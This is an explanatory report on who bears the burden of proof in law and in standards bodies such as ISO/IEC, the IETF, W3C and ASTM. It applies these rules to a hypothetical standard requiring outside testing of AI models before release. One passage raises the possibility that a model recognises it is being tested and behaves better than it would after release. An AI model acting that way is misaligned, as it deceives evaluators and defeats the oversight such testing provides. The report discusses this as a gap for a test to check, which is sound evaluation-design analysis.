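# Who Must Prove What in Technical Standards Bodies, and What AI Safety Rules Can Borrow

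## What a burden of proof is and why standards bodies need one

A technical standard is a document that sets out common requirements for a product, a process or a way of testing, such as the dimensions of a shipping container or the format of a web page. Committees write these standards, and most of their members work for manufacturers, laboratories, government agencies or universities. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national standards bodies, one for each country. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols that carry internet traffic, lets anyone take part. ASTM International and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) have their own members. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, an intergovernmental body that two United Nations agencies set up, writes food standards.

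Nobody has to follow a standard just because a committee has published it. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade distinguishes voluntary standards from mandatory "technical regulations", although *The 'Standard' in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements* finds the definition of a standard unclear enough to leave regulators uncertain. A voluntary standard can become binding in several ways. When a building code cites a test method, the method becomes law. The WTO agreement obliges governments, with some exceptions, to base their regulations on the relevant international standards. In the European Union, the Commission can request a standard to support a law, which makes it a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has officially cited that standard, authorities presume that a product that meets it also meets the law, which is called a presumption of conformity. Private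 buyers impose standards by contract when they refuse suppliers who lack a certificate, and ministries do so by writing standards into their tenders.

So it can matter a good deal what a committee does when it cannot tell whether a proposed requirement is justified. Leaving the requirement out is also a decision, and somebody bears the consequences. Every standards body therefore needs rules, written or unwritten, for who must provide evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens if nobody can provide enough. Lawyers call this the burden of proof, and they have spent about two centuries distinguishing the things the phrase covers.

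### The parts of the burden

Andrew Ondecko worked as a coal miner for 31 years and then claimed disability benefits for black lung disease. The medical evidence for and against his claim was equally convincing. Under the US Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, the miner won such ties, so the department's judge found that Ondecko had the disease and that it had disabled him. The US Supreme Court struck down the rule by six votes to three in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Under a federal statute, "the proponent of a rule or order has the burden of proof". The proponent in a benefits case is the claimant, so the same evenly balanced evidence that was enough to win under the true doubt rule now means the claimant must lose.

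The dispute was over which of two things "burden of proof" means. The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence or reason before anyone has to consider a claim. A miner who files no medical report fails at this point. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the question is still open after all the evidence is in. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who wrote for the majority, traced the distinction to an 1833 Massachusetts judgment and concluded that the statute meant the burden of persuasion. When one side makes a strong argument, the other has to reply, so the burden of production passes back and forth during a case, while the burden of persuasion stays with the same side throughout.

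The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for a party to meet its burden. *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs* (Walton, 2010) sets out four levels. A "scintilla" of evidence is a single argument for the claim. A "preponderance of the evidence" means more weight for the claim than against it. "Clear and convincing" evidence must outweigh the other side by a set margin, and proof "beyond reasonable doubt" also requires that there be very little weight against the claim.

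Sometimes the parties dispute only the standard of proof. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the law required a food distributor to prove that its sales representatives fell outside the overtime rules, and the parties disagreed only about how strong that proof had to be. The lower courts had required clear and convincing evidence, and the company had lost. The justices unanimously held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough and sent the case back. The workers had argued for the higher standard partly because the employer controls much of the evidence. The Court rejected that argument because employers also hold most of the evidence in discrimination cases, where the preponderance standard applies.

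The last two parts are the default and the presumption. The default is what happens if nobody meets the burden. In Ondecko's case, it was no benefits. A presumption is a conclusion that the decision-maker takes as true until someone produces evidence against it. Ondecko was helped by one. If a miner with black lung has worked in the mines for at least ten years, the judge presumes that the mines caused the disease, and anyone who disagrees has to show otherwise. *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) likewise describes a presumption as a status attached to a claim that shifts a burden of proof within a discussion. A presumption shifts the burden on one issue at a time, so it is narrower than a rule that decides every tie for the same side.

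A burden of proof matters more when the decision-maker knows less. In *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, an essay on Richard Gaskins's book about burdens of proof, Solum (1994) uses the example of an injury claim in which the plaintiff must show that the defendant caused the harm. If the jury is certain either way, the burden doesn't affect the outcome. If the evidence reveals nothing, the burden of persuasion alone decides the case, and the plaintiff loses. Anywhere in between, the jury needs the standard of proof. Under a preponderance rule, the plaintiff still loses if there is a 50% chance that the defendant caused the harm.

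### From the courtroom to the committee

The parts of a burden of proof apply fairly well to a standards committee. A member who wants a new clause has to bring draft text and a reason for it, which is a burden of production. If the committee leaves the clause out whenever it cannot decide, that member also carries the burden of persuasion, and the default is the existing text or no standard at all. Committees seldom write down a standard of proof, but the voting or consensus rule partly serves as one, because a proposal that needs nearly everyone's support will usually need better evidence than one that needs a bare majority.

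A court mostly asks whether something is true, while a committee asks what to do, and Walton thought this difference changed where the burden of proof belongs. He adapts a Rhode Island legislative debate over no-fault car insurance into an imagined exchange. One side demands proof that the new system would lower premiums, the other demands proof that it would not, and they are soon arguing about who has to prove what. Walton argues that neither side should start with the heavier burden, even where serious public harm is possible. Burdens arise as people make arguments. Someone who alleges grave and irreversible harm must bring at least a scintilla of evidence for it. The proponent of the action must then show that it is safe, to a level that depends on how serious and likely the harm is and on the action's expected benefits, and the best-supported proposal wins at the end.

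This is attractive for the long middle of a debate, but it gives no answer when two proposals are equally strong, and there still has to be an outcome. Walton himself illustrates this with an example from the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A man picks up a purse from a crowded pavement and a stranger claims it. As long as the finder is in doubt, he does nothing, and the stranger goes without the purse. Likewise, if a committee assigns no burden at the outset, the existing text stands while the committee is in doubt, and whoever wanted the change loses.

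Later writers took Walton's view further and held that proposals in a deliberation carry no burden of proof at all. Godden and Wells (2022) reject this in *Burdens of Proposing*. They distinguish proposing an option for discussion from recommending that the group adopt it. A proposer, if challenged, must show that the option is possible, and a recommender must show that the group ought to adopt it. In a committee, a member who proposes a testing requirement for discussion should be able to show that laboratories can carry out the test. The member who moves to adopt the requirement must show why the committee should impose it.

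A rule about who must prove what, set before a dispute begins, also gives the parties one less thing to fight over, though it won't make them agree. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) recounts that Gaskins saw people commonly argue in public that "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Two sides can both argue this way indefinitely without having to find anything out. Gaskins believed that this habit hardens conflicts, a claim that *The Enlightenment of Dialectics* (Klass and Faigenbaum, 1994) summarizes as polarization that grows ever harder to resolve.

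### The rule proposer and the developer

In this report, the rule proposer is whoever asks a body to adopt or change a standard or rule. The objector is whoever opposes adopting the proposed text, whether because it is too weak, too strict or technically wrong. The developer is whoever wants to build, release or sell the product or AI model that the rule would govern. The first two roles concern the debate over the text and the third concerns the product or model, so one company can easily be both objector and developer.

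When a committee decides whether to adopt a rule, the burden of proof may lie on whoever proposed it. Whether a product may go on the market is a separate question, and there the burden may lie on the developer. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, notes that the law prohibits some future conduct by default and permits other conduct by default. Nobody may drive until they have shown that they can, but a person may go about their life unless the state proves grounds to commit them to an institution.

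Companies have an interest in treating the two as the same. The textbook chapter *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance*, from the CAUL OER Collective, describes an imaginary pesticide manufacturer that plans to keep selling its product and tells a worried gardener it is safe because the gardener has no evidence that it isn't. The manufacturer talks like an objector waiting for someone else to make a case, but it is the one putting a chemical on other people's tomatoes, so it is fair to ask why the gardener should have to prove anything.

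Walton describes a real case in which contaminated heparin, a blood-thinning drug with some ingredients from abroad, had killed patients in the United States. A member of a congressional committee complained that the Food and Drug Administration had to show at the border that a shipment was unsafe, and suggested that the importer should have to prove it safe. The case involves both burdens. The importer was in the developer's role, and would have had to meet the burden of proof at the border under the suggested change. The committee member was in the rule proposer's role, and first had to persuade Congress that the change was worth making.

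This order applies generally. A rule that puts a burden on developers is itself a proposal that somebody has to get adopted. If the adopting body demands strong evidence from rule proposers, developers may never face a burden of their own, even if giving them one would be sensible. The roles can also swap once a testing clause is in a standard. A company that wants it deleted at the next revision is then the rule proposer, and the clause stays if there is a tie.

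### A test clause with evenly balanced evidence

Suppose a committee is writing a standard for AI developers, and a law or a set of large contracts will make it binding. One member proposes a clause requiring an outside laboratory to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release. A company on the committee with a model ready to ship objects that the test would delay release by three months and catch nothing that its own checks miss. The members hear all the evidence on whether releasing a model without this test is safe enough, and the evidence is exactly balanced.

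If the rule proposer bears the burden of persuasion, the committee leaves the clause out because the proposer has not shown that releasing the model untested is too dangerous. The model then ships without the test. If the developer bears the burden, it has not shown that releasing the model untested is safe enough, so the model waits until a laboratory has run the test or the developer has found better evidence.

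| State of the evidence | Rule proposer bears the burden | Developer bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly favours testing | Model waits for the test | Model waits for the test |
| Evenly balanced | Model ships untested | Model waits for the test |
| Clearly favours release | Model ships untested | Model ships untested |

The only difference is in the middle row, where the evidence is tied. Kaplow notes that a perfect tie has zero probability on a continuous scale, but that people who weigh evidence may treat a whole range of close cases as ties, so "more likely than not" becomes in effect something like 55%. A committee that never puts a number on its doubts probably treats a wider range of cases as ties than a court does.

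The table also leaves out the stakes. For decisions that permit or forbid future conduct, Kaplow asks what happens if the decision-maker becomes slightly readier to forbid. The change is worth making as long as

(harmful acts newly stopped) × (harm of each − its private benefit) > (harmless acts newly stopped) × (private benefit of each).

If one of ten borderline models would do harm, each is 90% likely to be harmless, so a preponderance rule would release all ten. That rule takes into account only the likelihoods, not the size of the two possible mistakes. If releasing a harmless model is worth 1 unit and releasing the harmful one causes a net loss of 50, holding back all ten avoids the loss of 50 and gives up a gain of 9. If the loss were 5 instead of 50, releasing all ten would be right.

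The sum needs a probability, and for a new kind of harm there may be none. Solum calls this ignorance, as opposed to risk, where the odds are known at least roughly. Under ignorance, one can treat every outcome as equally likely, choose the option with the least bad worst case, or choose the option with the best best case. Solum finds no general argument that any of these is more rational than the others. Choosing the least bad worst case is close to the precautionary principle, a family of principles under which lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm.

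Sometimes evidence is missing because of what a party did, and a burden rule can address that. In one of Solum's hypothetical cases, a manufacturer routinely shreds its old files every two years, including papers that would have decided a rival's antitrust claim. Nobody can say what the files would have shown, but a court could presume that evidence a party unreasonably destroyed would have counted against it. The manufacturer would then have to prove its innocence without its own records. A developer that never ran a test has destroyed nothing, so the comparison is loose. Cost may be the better reason to put the burden on the developer. Hay and Spier (1997) point out that a well-placed burden of proof can reduce what the parties spend on gathering evidence. Before release, the developer has the model, and the rule proposer usually has no access to it.

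## What the proposer of a standard must show

Before a committee can deadlock over a clause, someone has to propose it and carry it through several rounds of drafting and voting. Standards bodies differ in what they ask that person to produce. ISO and IEC ask for a written case and several countries willing to do the work. W3C asks for working software, and so does the IETF, though usually much later in the process than its reputation suggests. The organisations that write American building and fire codes ask for a reason and some technical backing, plus a statement of cost for building codes.

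### Starting a standard at ISO or IEC

ISO and IEC now share a single set of procedures, which ISO (2026) told its committees would take effect on 5 October 2026. Under these rules, only a national standards body, the secretariat of the committee, another committee, a recognised partner organisation, or the central management of ISO or IEC can propose an international standard. A company or campaign group must first persuade one of them to do so.

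The formal document is a "new work item proposal". ISO/IEC (2026) put the onus on the proposer to make a substantial case for the standard's "market relevance" and to give national bodies solid information on which to base their votes. The proposer also has to define the scope, list existing standards and regulations on the subject, describe who would gain or lose, name a project leader and attach a draft or at least an outline. If the work does not fit the committee's business plan, the proposer has to explain why.

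Evidence that there is a problem to solve is welcome but nearly optional. ISO/IEC list supporting material that proposers should consider but need not provide, such as figures on the size of an economic or social problem, expected sales of the standard, or a statement of its benefits to society. The list also suggests a cost-benefit comparison, which counts the cost of producing the document but not the cost of complying with it. The proposer must set out the impacts the standard is meant to have but does not have to prove that it will have them, so the burden is one of production and is not heavy for a competent proposer.

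The committee then votes. In ISO and IEC, approval requires two-thirds of the voting P-members, the national bodies that take an active part in the committee. At least four of the members in favour must also commit experts to the project, or at least five if the committee has more than 16 members. In a committee of 30, even a unanimous vote fails if only four members will send experts, though the proposer can ask for four more weeks to find a fifth. Where very few countries have the relevant knowledge, the committee can ask for permission to start with fewer. The requirement weeds out standards that many countries want but hardly any will help write, and it has little to do with whether the proposal is right.

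Once the committee accepts the project, a working group writes a draft. The committee circulates it for comment, normally for eight weeks, and revises it until the chair judges there is consensus. An enquiry draft then goes to all national bodies for a 12-week vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee wants no technical changes after that, ISO or IEC publishes the standard. Otherwise a final draft usually goes to a six-week vote with the same thresholds.

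A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months, though one extension of up to a year is possible. Time that laboratories spend comparing their results on a test method does not count toward the limit. No vote is therefore needed to end up with no standard, so delay helps whoever opposes the text.

### Technical Specifications and other lower rungs

A committee that cannot agree on an International Standard can still publish a Technical Specification if the subject is still developing or a draft standard has failed its vote. It can publish a Publicly Available Specification if the market urgently needs something. Both types of document may contain requirements.

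Because the thresholds differ, a draft can fail as an International Standard but pass as a Technical Specification with the same votes. Suppose 30 P-members vote, no other national body votes, and the result is 21 to nine. The 70% support is above the required two-thirds, but the 30% opposition is above the one-quarter limit for an International Standard, so the draft fails. It would pass as a Technical Specification, which has no limit on negative votes.

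| Document | Needed for publication | Minimum in favour, if 30 P-members vote and nobody else does | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 23 | No fixed limit, with periodic review |
| Technical Specification | Two-thirds of P-members voting | 20 | No fixed limit, with periodic review |
| Publicly Available Specification | Simple majority of P-members voting | 16 | Six years at most |

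Work is also easier to start on a Publicly Available Specification, the lowest-level document. It needs only a simple majority, provided enough members commit experts, whereas a new Technical Specification needs the same two-thirds approval as a new International Standard. At the end of the six years, the committee must convert the document into another type, or ISO or IEC withdraws it. Competing specifications on the same subject can coexist as long as they don't conflict with an International Standard.

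If a voting threshold works as a rough standard of proof, these documents let a committee apply a lower one in return for a weaker result. This softens the all-or-nothing default, but a proposer has to plan for it, because ISO no longer allows a draft that fails its public vote to be converted into a Publicly Available Specification. A proposer who expects about 17 votes out of 30 should aim for a Publicly Available Specification from the start.

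### Running code

The IETF's approach grew out of irritation with committees of this kind. In the 1980s ISO and IEC were developing a family of networking standards called Open Systems Interconnection. Huston recounts in *Running Code* (2021) that the effort produced a great deal of paper but only fragmentary software, and that it was doubtful whether different versions worked together. Internet engineers meanwhile had free software that worked. At an IETF meeting in 1992, David Clark of MIT summed up their creed as "rough consensus and running code". "Running code" meant that strangers should be able to build working software from the specification alone, and that their versions should work with each other.

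The formal rules require less than the slogan implies. IETF specifications have two maturity levels. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft that would consolidate the existing rules, describes the lower level, Proposed Standard, as a stable specification that has had significant review and enough community interest to seem valuable. An implementation is usually not required, although having one is a strong argument in the specification's favour. The higher level, Internet Standard, requires at least two independent implementations that work together, with widespread deployment and successful use. The specification must also have no unused features that make it much harder to implement. According to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page, the draft was in its working group's last call for comments in July 2026, but on these points it repeats rules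 already in force.

Those rules date from 2011, when *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) merged the top two of three levels. To leave the bottom level before then, a specification needed a formal report showing that two implementations worked together. Hardly any specification left it, and the change did not help much. When Huston counted in August 2021, the IETF had published 4,832 standards-track documents, of which 79% were Proposed Standards and only 122, or 2.5%, were Internet Standards or parts of one. He thinks this is because engineers see no practical difference between the levels. So the IETF's demanding evidence requirement applies to a promotion that few people seek.

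Some working groups set a higher bar themselves. The group for routing between networks commonly asks for implementation reports before it sends a draft forward. In the group for the domain name system, some software vendors were tired of new features and refused to write any code until the IETF had published the specification as a Proposed Standard. If vendors did the same in a group that waited for implementations, no draft would move forward.

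W3C requires evidence before a specification can move from Candidate Recommendation to Recommendation, the finished standard. In *Organize a Technical Report Transition (2025 Process)*, W3C asks the group developing the specification to document how it will demonstrate adequate implementation experience. The group might promise two complete implementations, or show that each feature works in at least two products even if no single product has them all. Optional features that do not affect whether products work together may need less testing. The group can also mark features as "at risk" and drop them later if nobody builds them. In August 2025 W3C abolished an intermediate stage between Candidate Recommendation and Recommendation but kept the qualifications for a Recommendation (W3C, 2025).

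It helps to state beforehand what will count as proof, because the requirement is then harder to weaken after disappointing results. But a W3C group that lacks a final implementation report may still give W3C's staff a reason to approve the specification without one.

If two browsers built by different companies draw the same page from the same specification, the specification is clear enough to build from, but this does not show what will happen when millions of people use it. Huston points out that engineers cannot reliably predict whether a protocol will scale, and he thinks a standard that had proved itself on every count would be a historical document that "merely blesses what has worked so far". The IETF's one allowance for possible damage is that its steering group may require implementation or operational experience, even for a Proposed Standard, if the specification affects core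 internet protocols or could seriously disrupt operations. Harm that the new standard might cause can therefore increase what the proposer must show, but harm that might follow from having no standard does not change it.

### Changes to building and fire codes

In building and fire safety, the main purpose of a proposed rule is usually to prevent harm. The International Code Council (ICC) publishes model building codes, and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes fire and electrical codes. American states and cities adopt many of these codes into law, often with local changes. Both organisations let anyone propose a change to their codes.

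The proposer must supply the exact wording of the change and explain in writing what is wrong with the present text. Both organisations ask for substantiation, meaning the technical information that supports the explanation. The ICC also requires the proposer to state whether the change would raise, lower or not affect the cost of construction, and to justify the answer. It treats a proposal without this information as incomplete and does not process it.

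A fire chief who wants to require sprinklers in all new houses would have to write the clause, explain why smoke alarms and exits are not enough, attach evidence such as fire records or test results, and say how much a sprinkler system adds to the price of a house. The evidence about deaths belongs in her reason and substantiation. No rule sets how strong it has to be, and voters decide that case by case. If they reject the change, the old code stays in force, and new houses still need the exits and alarms.

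### A safety standard where no rule exists

These bodies mostly require a proposer to show that somebody wants the standard and that people can follow it. Only the building and fire codes come close to requiring proposers to show that a rule will reduce harm.

For most standards this is sensible. If a committee publishes a file format that nobody needs, people ignore it and the committee has wasted some meetings. If it fails to publish a useful one, companies can get by with their own formats until somebody tries again. Neither mistake is likely to hurt anyone, so a committee loses little by waiting for better evidence.

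A safety standard for a new technology fits this scheme badly. Suppose someone proposes the outside-testing clause for AI models imagined earlier, and no law or standard yet covers the subject. At ISO or IEC, the proposer would start by showing market relevance. Insurers, ministries and large customers might well want a common test. But the people most exposed to a dangerous model may never buy one, and the developers who would have to use the standard may not want it. ISO and IEC accept benefits to society as part of the case, but a proposer with good evidence of danger and no interested buyers could still find it harder to get started than one with interested buyers and hardly any evidence.

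The proposer would then need experts from four or five countries, but a few companies in a few countries build the most capable models. The exception for scarce knowledge might help. Time is a bigger difficulty. The company in the example was complaining about a three-month delay, while the vote on the proposal, the comment period and the enquiry vote normally take 32 weeks in total, excluding drafting, and the project may run for three years.

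An IETF or W3C style of evidence would be more useful, up to a point. Two laboratories could run the proposed test independently on the same model and compare results. If they disagreed, the test would not be ready. Agreement would show that laboratories can run the test consistently, but not that models that pass are safe, or that the test catches anything the developer's own checks miss, which was the company's objection. The laboratories would also need the developer's model, so a developer that dislikes the clause can block the evidence by declining to take part, like the vendors who would not write code for a draft.

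Failure would also do more harm here than with a building code. If the fire chief's proposal fails, the old code stays in force. AI developers have no earlier standard to fall back on, so if the proposal fails or runs out of time, they can still release models without any outside test. In both cases the existing situation continues, but that protects people only if some protection is already in place.

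A Publicly Available Specification, the lowest level of ISO and IEC standards document, looks like the best route for such a proposer. Sixteen votes out of 30 would be enough to publish the test in this form, and laboratories would have up to six years to try it and find its faults. By then the proposer might have the evidence to win a larger majority. In the meantime the specification would be voluntary, so developers could ignore it and still ship their models. A ministry could change that by requiring the specification in its tenders, which would also give the laboratories some models to test.

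## What counts as a valid objection

Committee members who oppose a draft have to say why, but standards bodies differ in what kind of reason they accept and how much work it makes for the draft's supporters. ISO and IEC count a vote against a draft only if the reason is technical. ASTM accepts any written reason, and a single one stops the draft until the committee has dealt with it. At the IETF, one unanswered technical problem is enough to hold up a draft that almost everyone supports.

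### Technical comments at ISO and IEC

A national body that finds a draft unacceptable has to vote no and send comments "of a technical nature". If it sends none, ISO/IEC do not count its vote. A body that votes yes need not give a reason. A yes vote cannot be conditional on changes, so a body that will accept a draft only if one clause is fixed has to vote no.

The voting rules do not define "technical". When it is unclear whether a comment is technical, the committee's secretary must contact the national body within two weeks of the end of the vote. If they cannot agree, the question goes to the technical management board, which oversees the committees.

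A decision about two votes can change the result. Suppose a draft International Standard contains the outside-testing clause for AI models imagined earlier. Thirty P-members vote, 19 for and 11 against, and ten other national bodies vote in favour. The draft fails both tests for an International Standard. Only 63.3% of the P-members (19 of 30) are in favour, less than the required two-thirds, and 27.5% of all votes (11 of 40) are against, more than the quarter allowed.

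Now suppose that two of the 11 opponents wrote only that it is wrong to certify such powerful models at all, and the board decides that this is not a technical comment. Excluding their votes leaves 28 P-member votes, of which 19 (67.9%) are in favour. Of the 38 votes overall, nine (23.7%) are against. The draft now passes both tests, although nobody has changed their mind. Excluding only one vote would not have been enough, as the figures would have been 65.5% and 25.6%.

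Each of the two could have made its vote count by adding a single technical comment, for instance that the draft does not explain how a laboratory should set up the model for testing. The rule depends only on a comment's subject, so a trivial technical complaint counts in full while a carefully argued ethical one may not count at all. The rule probably stops few determined opponents, but it usually gives the committee something it can answer by changing the text.

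The committee must respond to every comment from the enquiry vote and try to resolve the negative votes, but a draft with enough votes can go ahead even if objections remain. Sustained opposition matters when a chair judges consensus earlier in the process, but the concept does not apply to these votes. Comments on the final draft come too late to change a text that passes, so ISO and IEC keep them for the standard's next review.

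The rules are looser for two kinds of vote. A national body that votes against starting a project only has to attach a justification, and the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether the justification is valid. "Any justification" is also enough for a vote against a Technical Report, a document that contains no requirements.

### What it takes to set an objection aside

An objection has more force at ASTM. ASTM International's *Regulations Governing ASTM Technical Committees* (2023) require a written statement with every negative vote, but the statement need not be technical. According to *ASTM Standards and Voting*, a guide for members from Standardization News, simply expressing dislike is not enough, and objectors should say which section or step needs to change and, if possible, suggest new wording.

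One negative vote stops the draft, even if the voter has no official vote. For example, a company with several people on a committee gets only one official vote, but any of them can stop the draft. Unless the objector withdraws the objection, the draft can move on only if the subcommittee finds the objection "not persuasive" or "not related" to the draft. Either finding needs a motion, an explanation, and a two-thirds vote. If the motion fails, or nobody makes one, the draft comes off the ballot.

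Suppose 29 official voters support a draft and one opposes it. That is 96.7% support, above the two-thirds needed in a subcommittee and the 90% needed in the main committee, but the one objection still stops the draft. If the subcommittee then votes 19 to 11 that the objection is not persuasive, the motion fails by one vote and the objection stands. When the subcommittee votes on this by ballot, the 11 do not have to explain their votes. So an ASTM objector has only a burden of production, and once the objector meets it, the draft's supporters carry the burden of persuasion. If the draft has the votes it needs, the chair can recommend that the subcommittee not reconsider an objection it has already rejected, so the objector cannot reuse the same reason indefinitely.

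Many American standards bodies, including ASTM for some of its standards, also follow the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which approves documents as American National Standards. ANSI (2025) requires these bodies to try to resolve every objection that comes with comments related to the proposal, and to tell each objector in writing what they decided and why. If an objection remains unresolved, the body must show it to the voters and let them change their votes. ANSI lets each body set its own approval threshold and gives two-thirds as an example. These rules were still in force, unchanged, in February 2026 (ANSI, 2026).

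The IETF decides by rough consensus rather than by counting votes. A working group must answer every objection but need not satisfy every objector. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains the idea with two deliberately extreme examples. It describes principles rather than binding procedure, though it went through the IETF's consensus process.

In one example, about a hundred people in a working group support a new protocol, and five object that it will congest the network because it has no way to slow down when traffic builds up. Nobody answers them. The chair asks for final comments, and a hundred people write that the document is ready. Resnick concludes that there is not even rough consensus, because the problem is still open.

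In the other example, a small group has about six active experts, and all but one want to keep a well-known algorithm. The exception prefers an algorithm they invented, which is more elegant and works especially well on their own hardware. The others reply that the existing algorithm works acceptably, even on that hardware, and that a new one is riskier. The objector then gets a hundred people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, to write in support. The chair asks each of them for new information, and none has any. Resnick thinks the chair can declare rough consensus for the existing algorithm, with about five people for it and a hundred against.

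An objection's validity does not depend on the person who made it. If someone raises a serious problem and then disappears, the group still has to address it. If two members agree to drop their objections to each other's proposals, both problems remain unanswered. The group may decide that a real shortcoming is not worth fixing, but someone must explain why to the person who raised it.

W3C lets anyone, member or not, challenge a decision by filing a Formal Objection. The rules in W3C (2023), which a new edition replaced in August 2025, required objectors to explain their objection. Objectors were also supposed to cite technical arguments and suggest changes, though the suggestions could be vague. A specification could not move to its next stage while a Formal Objection was unresolved. W3C's staff tried to mediate, and if they failed, the case went to a Council drawn from two of W3C's standing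 bodies. The Council could decide by simple majority and had to explain its decision.

In its guide to these cases, W3C places the "burden of convincing" on the objector. If the Council looked for arguments on an objector's behalf, it would work more slowly and would have to do the same for everyone else. More people would then bring it their disputes, and the working groups would decide less. The Council's record fits this rule. W3C lists ten formal cases. The Council overruled the objections in five and upheld one, about declaring obsolete a specification for making phones vibrate. In three others, everyone eligible and willing to serve on the Council accepted the staff's recommendation without a full hearing, and in one the chief executive decided. Ten cases is a small number, though, and mediation settles some objections before a Council meets.

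| Body | Who must give reasons | Who must reply | Vote needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | National bodies that vote no, with technical comments | The committee, to every comment in the enquiry vote | None on the objection itself. The draft needs two-thirds of P-members, with at most a quarter of all votes against |
| ASTM | Members who vote no, in writing | The subcommittee, with reasons for rejecting the objection | Two-thirds |
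| ANSI | Objectors, with comments related to the proposal | The body writing the standard, in writing | Set by each body, for example two-thirds |
| W3C (2023 rules) | The objector | The working group, then the Council | Council consensus or, failing that, a simple majority |
| IETF | The objector, who must raise a technical problem | The working group | No vote. The chair judges whether the group has answered |

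### Flaws, counterexamples and costs

All of these bodies accept an objection that shows a flaw in the text. If two laboratories follow the draft AI test on the same model and get opposite results, a member who reports this has a valid objection in any of them. The test's supporters can dispute the results or fix the test, but they cannot reasonably ignore the results.

A counterexample is a single case in which the text gives the wrong answer, such as a model that passed the test and later helped someone carry out an attack the test was meant to rule out. This is also a valid objection everywhere, but it may not be decisive. It refutes the claim that every passing model is safe, but the test may still be worth running, because a test that misses one dangerous model in ten still catches the other nine. An IETF group could accept that the counterexample shows a real shortcoming and still go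 ahead.

Objections about cost or delay are harder to classify. The company in the example complained that outside testing would delay its release by three months. At ISO or IEC, it would first have to persuade a national body to take up the complaint, and much would depend on the wording. "The procedure requires more repetitions than it needs to give a reliable result" is a technical comment, while "we would lose our lead over a competitor" probably is not, so the company would be wise to submit the first even though it may want to say the second.

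Under ANSI's rules, the company could not easily argue that outside testing has no place in a standard. ANSI excludes terms that are mainly commercial, but it allows a standard to require independent testing to protect health, safety or the environment, as long as the standard does not require a particular laboratory.

W3C has quite openly considered objections about who would lose money, though a hearing did not guarantee success. When it proposed a set of Privacy Principles for the web, publishers objected that they pay for journalism with advertising, which relies on some data about users. In a report for the Council, Lafon (2024), of W3C's staff, recorded their argument that advertising based only on a page's content could not replace advertising that uses this data. In May 2025 the Council overruled a related objection about the document's effect on competition (Le Hégaret, 2025).

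### "Nobody has shown this is safe"

Objectors can cite missing evidence against a strict rule or a lax one. The company can object to the outside-testing clause because nobody has shown that the test catches anything. If the committee instead drafts a clause that lets developers test their own models, a safety researcher can object that nobody has shown models released this way are safe. The rules of all five bodies allow both objections.

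Objections have to be specific. At ISO or IEC, a national body could write that the draft accepts a developer's own test results even though no one has studied how often such tests miss a dangerous capability. This objection identifies the clause and the missing evidence, and it is clearly technical. An objection that said only "AI is not safe" would be much more likely to go to the technical management board.

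The objector does not have to supply the missing study. At the IETF, the group would have to answer the point or explain why the gap does not matter. At ASTM, two-thirds of those voting would have to find the objection unpersuasive, and supporters who had no study either might not get that many votes. W3C would require more from the objector. Its guide gives "this is bad for privacy" as an example of an argument that is too vague, and "nobody has shown this is safe" is not much better on its own. The objector would have to give reasons to doubt that it is safe, with evidence and references.

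Committees are understandably cautious about treating a request for more evidence as a decisive objection, because almost every new proposal lacks some evidence. Someone who wants to block a text can always ask for another study, and a committee that accepted every such request would publish very little.

Resnick's examples suggest a reasonable limit. In the dispute over the two algorithms, the experts reject the new one partly because it is less well tried, and they don't have to prove that it would fail. The argument works because the existing algorithm is widely used and works acceptably, so they lose little by waiting.

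An appeal to ANSI had a similar structure. It concerned a standard for training forensic document examiners, who check whether handwriting or a document is genuine. For 20 years, two earlier documents had allowed the training to take two to four years. According to ANSI's (2026) summary, the appellant argued that the new standard dropped this flexibility "without adequate justification" and blamed the change on a committee dominated by one side. He could make this argument by pointing to an existing rule and asking why the committee had changed it, without having to show that the new training requirement would produce worse examiners.

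An AI safety researcher cannot fall back on an earlier AI standard, because there isn't one. The objection "nobody has shown this is safe" can keep a drug off the market when raised at a drug regulator, but in a standards committee it keeps a rule out of the standard, and the product that worries the objector goes on sale anyway.

The company does not have this problem, because if it objects that nobody has shown that outside testing works, and the committee agrees and deletes the clause, the company gets what it wanted. The rules treat the two objections alike, but the default favours the company. At ISO or IEC, a national body that shares the researcher's worry cannot make its yes vote conditional on a stronger clause, so it has to vote for a standard it considers too weak or risk having none. It would do better to press for the stronger clause while the committee is still drafting.

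### Harms that nobody can demonstrate yet

Some objections predict a failure that has not happened. The five people in Resnick's example predicted congestion before anyone had used the protocol widely enough to clog a network. Resnick still thinks the group had to answer them. They could explain how the failure would happen and what safeguard the design lacked.

An objector to an AI testing standard can point to a specific gap in the draft. For example, the draft might not check whether a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it would after release. The objector need not have caught a model doing this in that particular test. The committee can still act on the objection by adding a check or explaining why the test would work without one.

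W3C's guide supports requiring more than a bare assertion from an objector, but less than conclusive proof. The Council should not dismiss an objection merely because the objector lacks "incontrovertible proof", and it may investigate further if it sees possible merit in a claim. The objector must still convince the Council in the end. This standard seems about right for a predicted harm, since requiring conclusive proof would mean waiting until the harm had happened.

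ISO and IEC set no standard of proof for a negative vote, so a technical comment about a remote possibility counts as much as one about an obvious defect. At ASTM, an objection based on a prediction stands if more than a third of those voting decline to find it unpersuasive. These bodies are therefore more open to speculative objections than W3C, although none seems to have designed its rules with speculative harms in mind.

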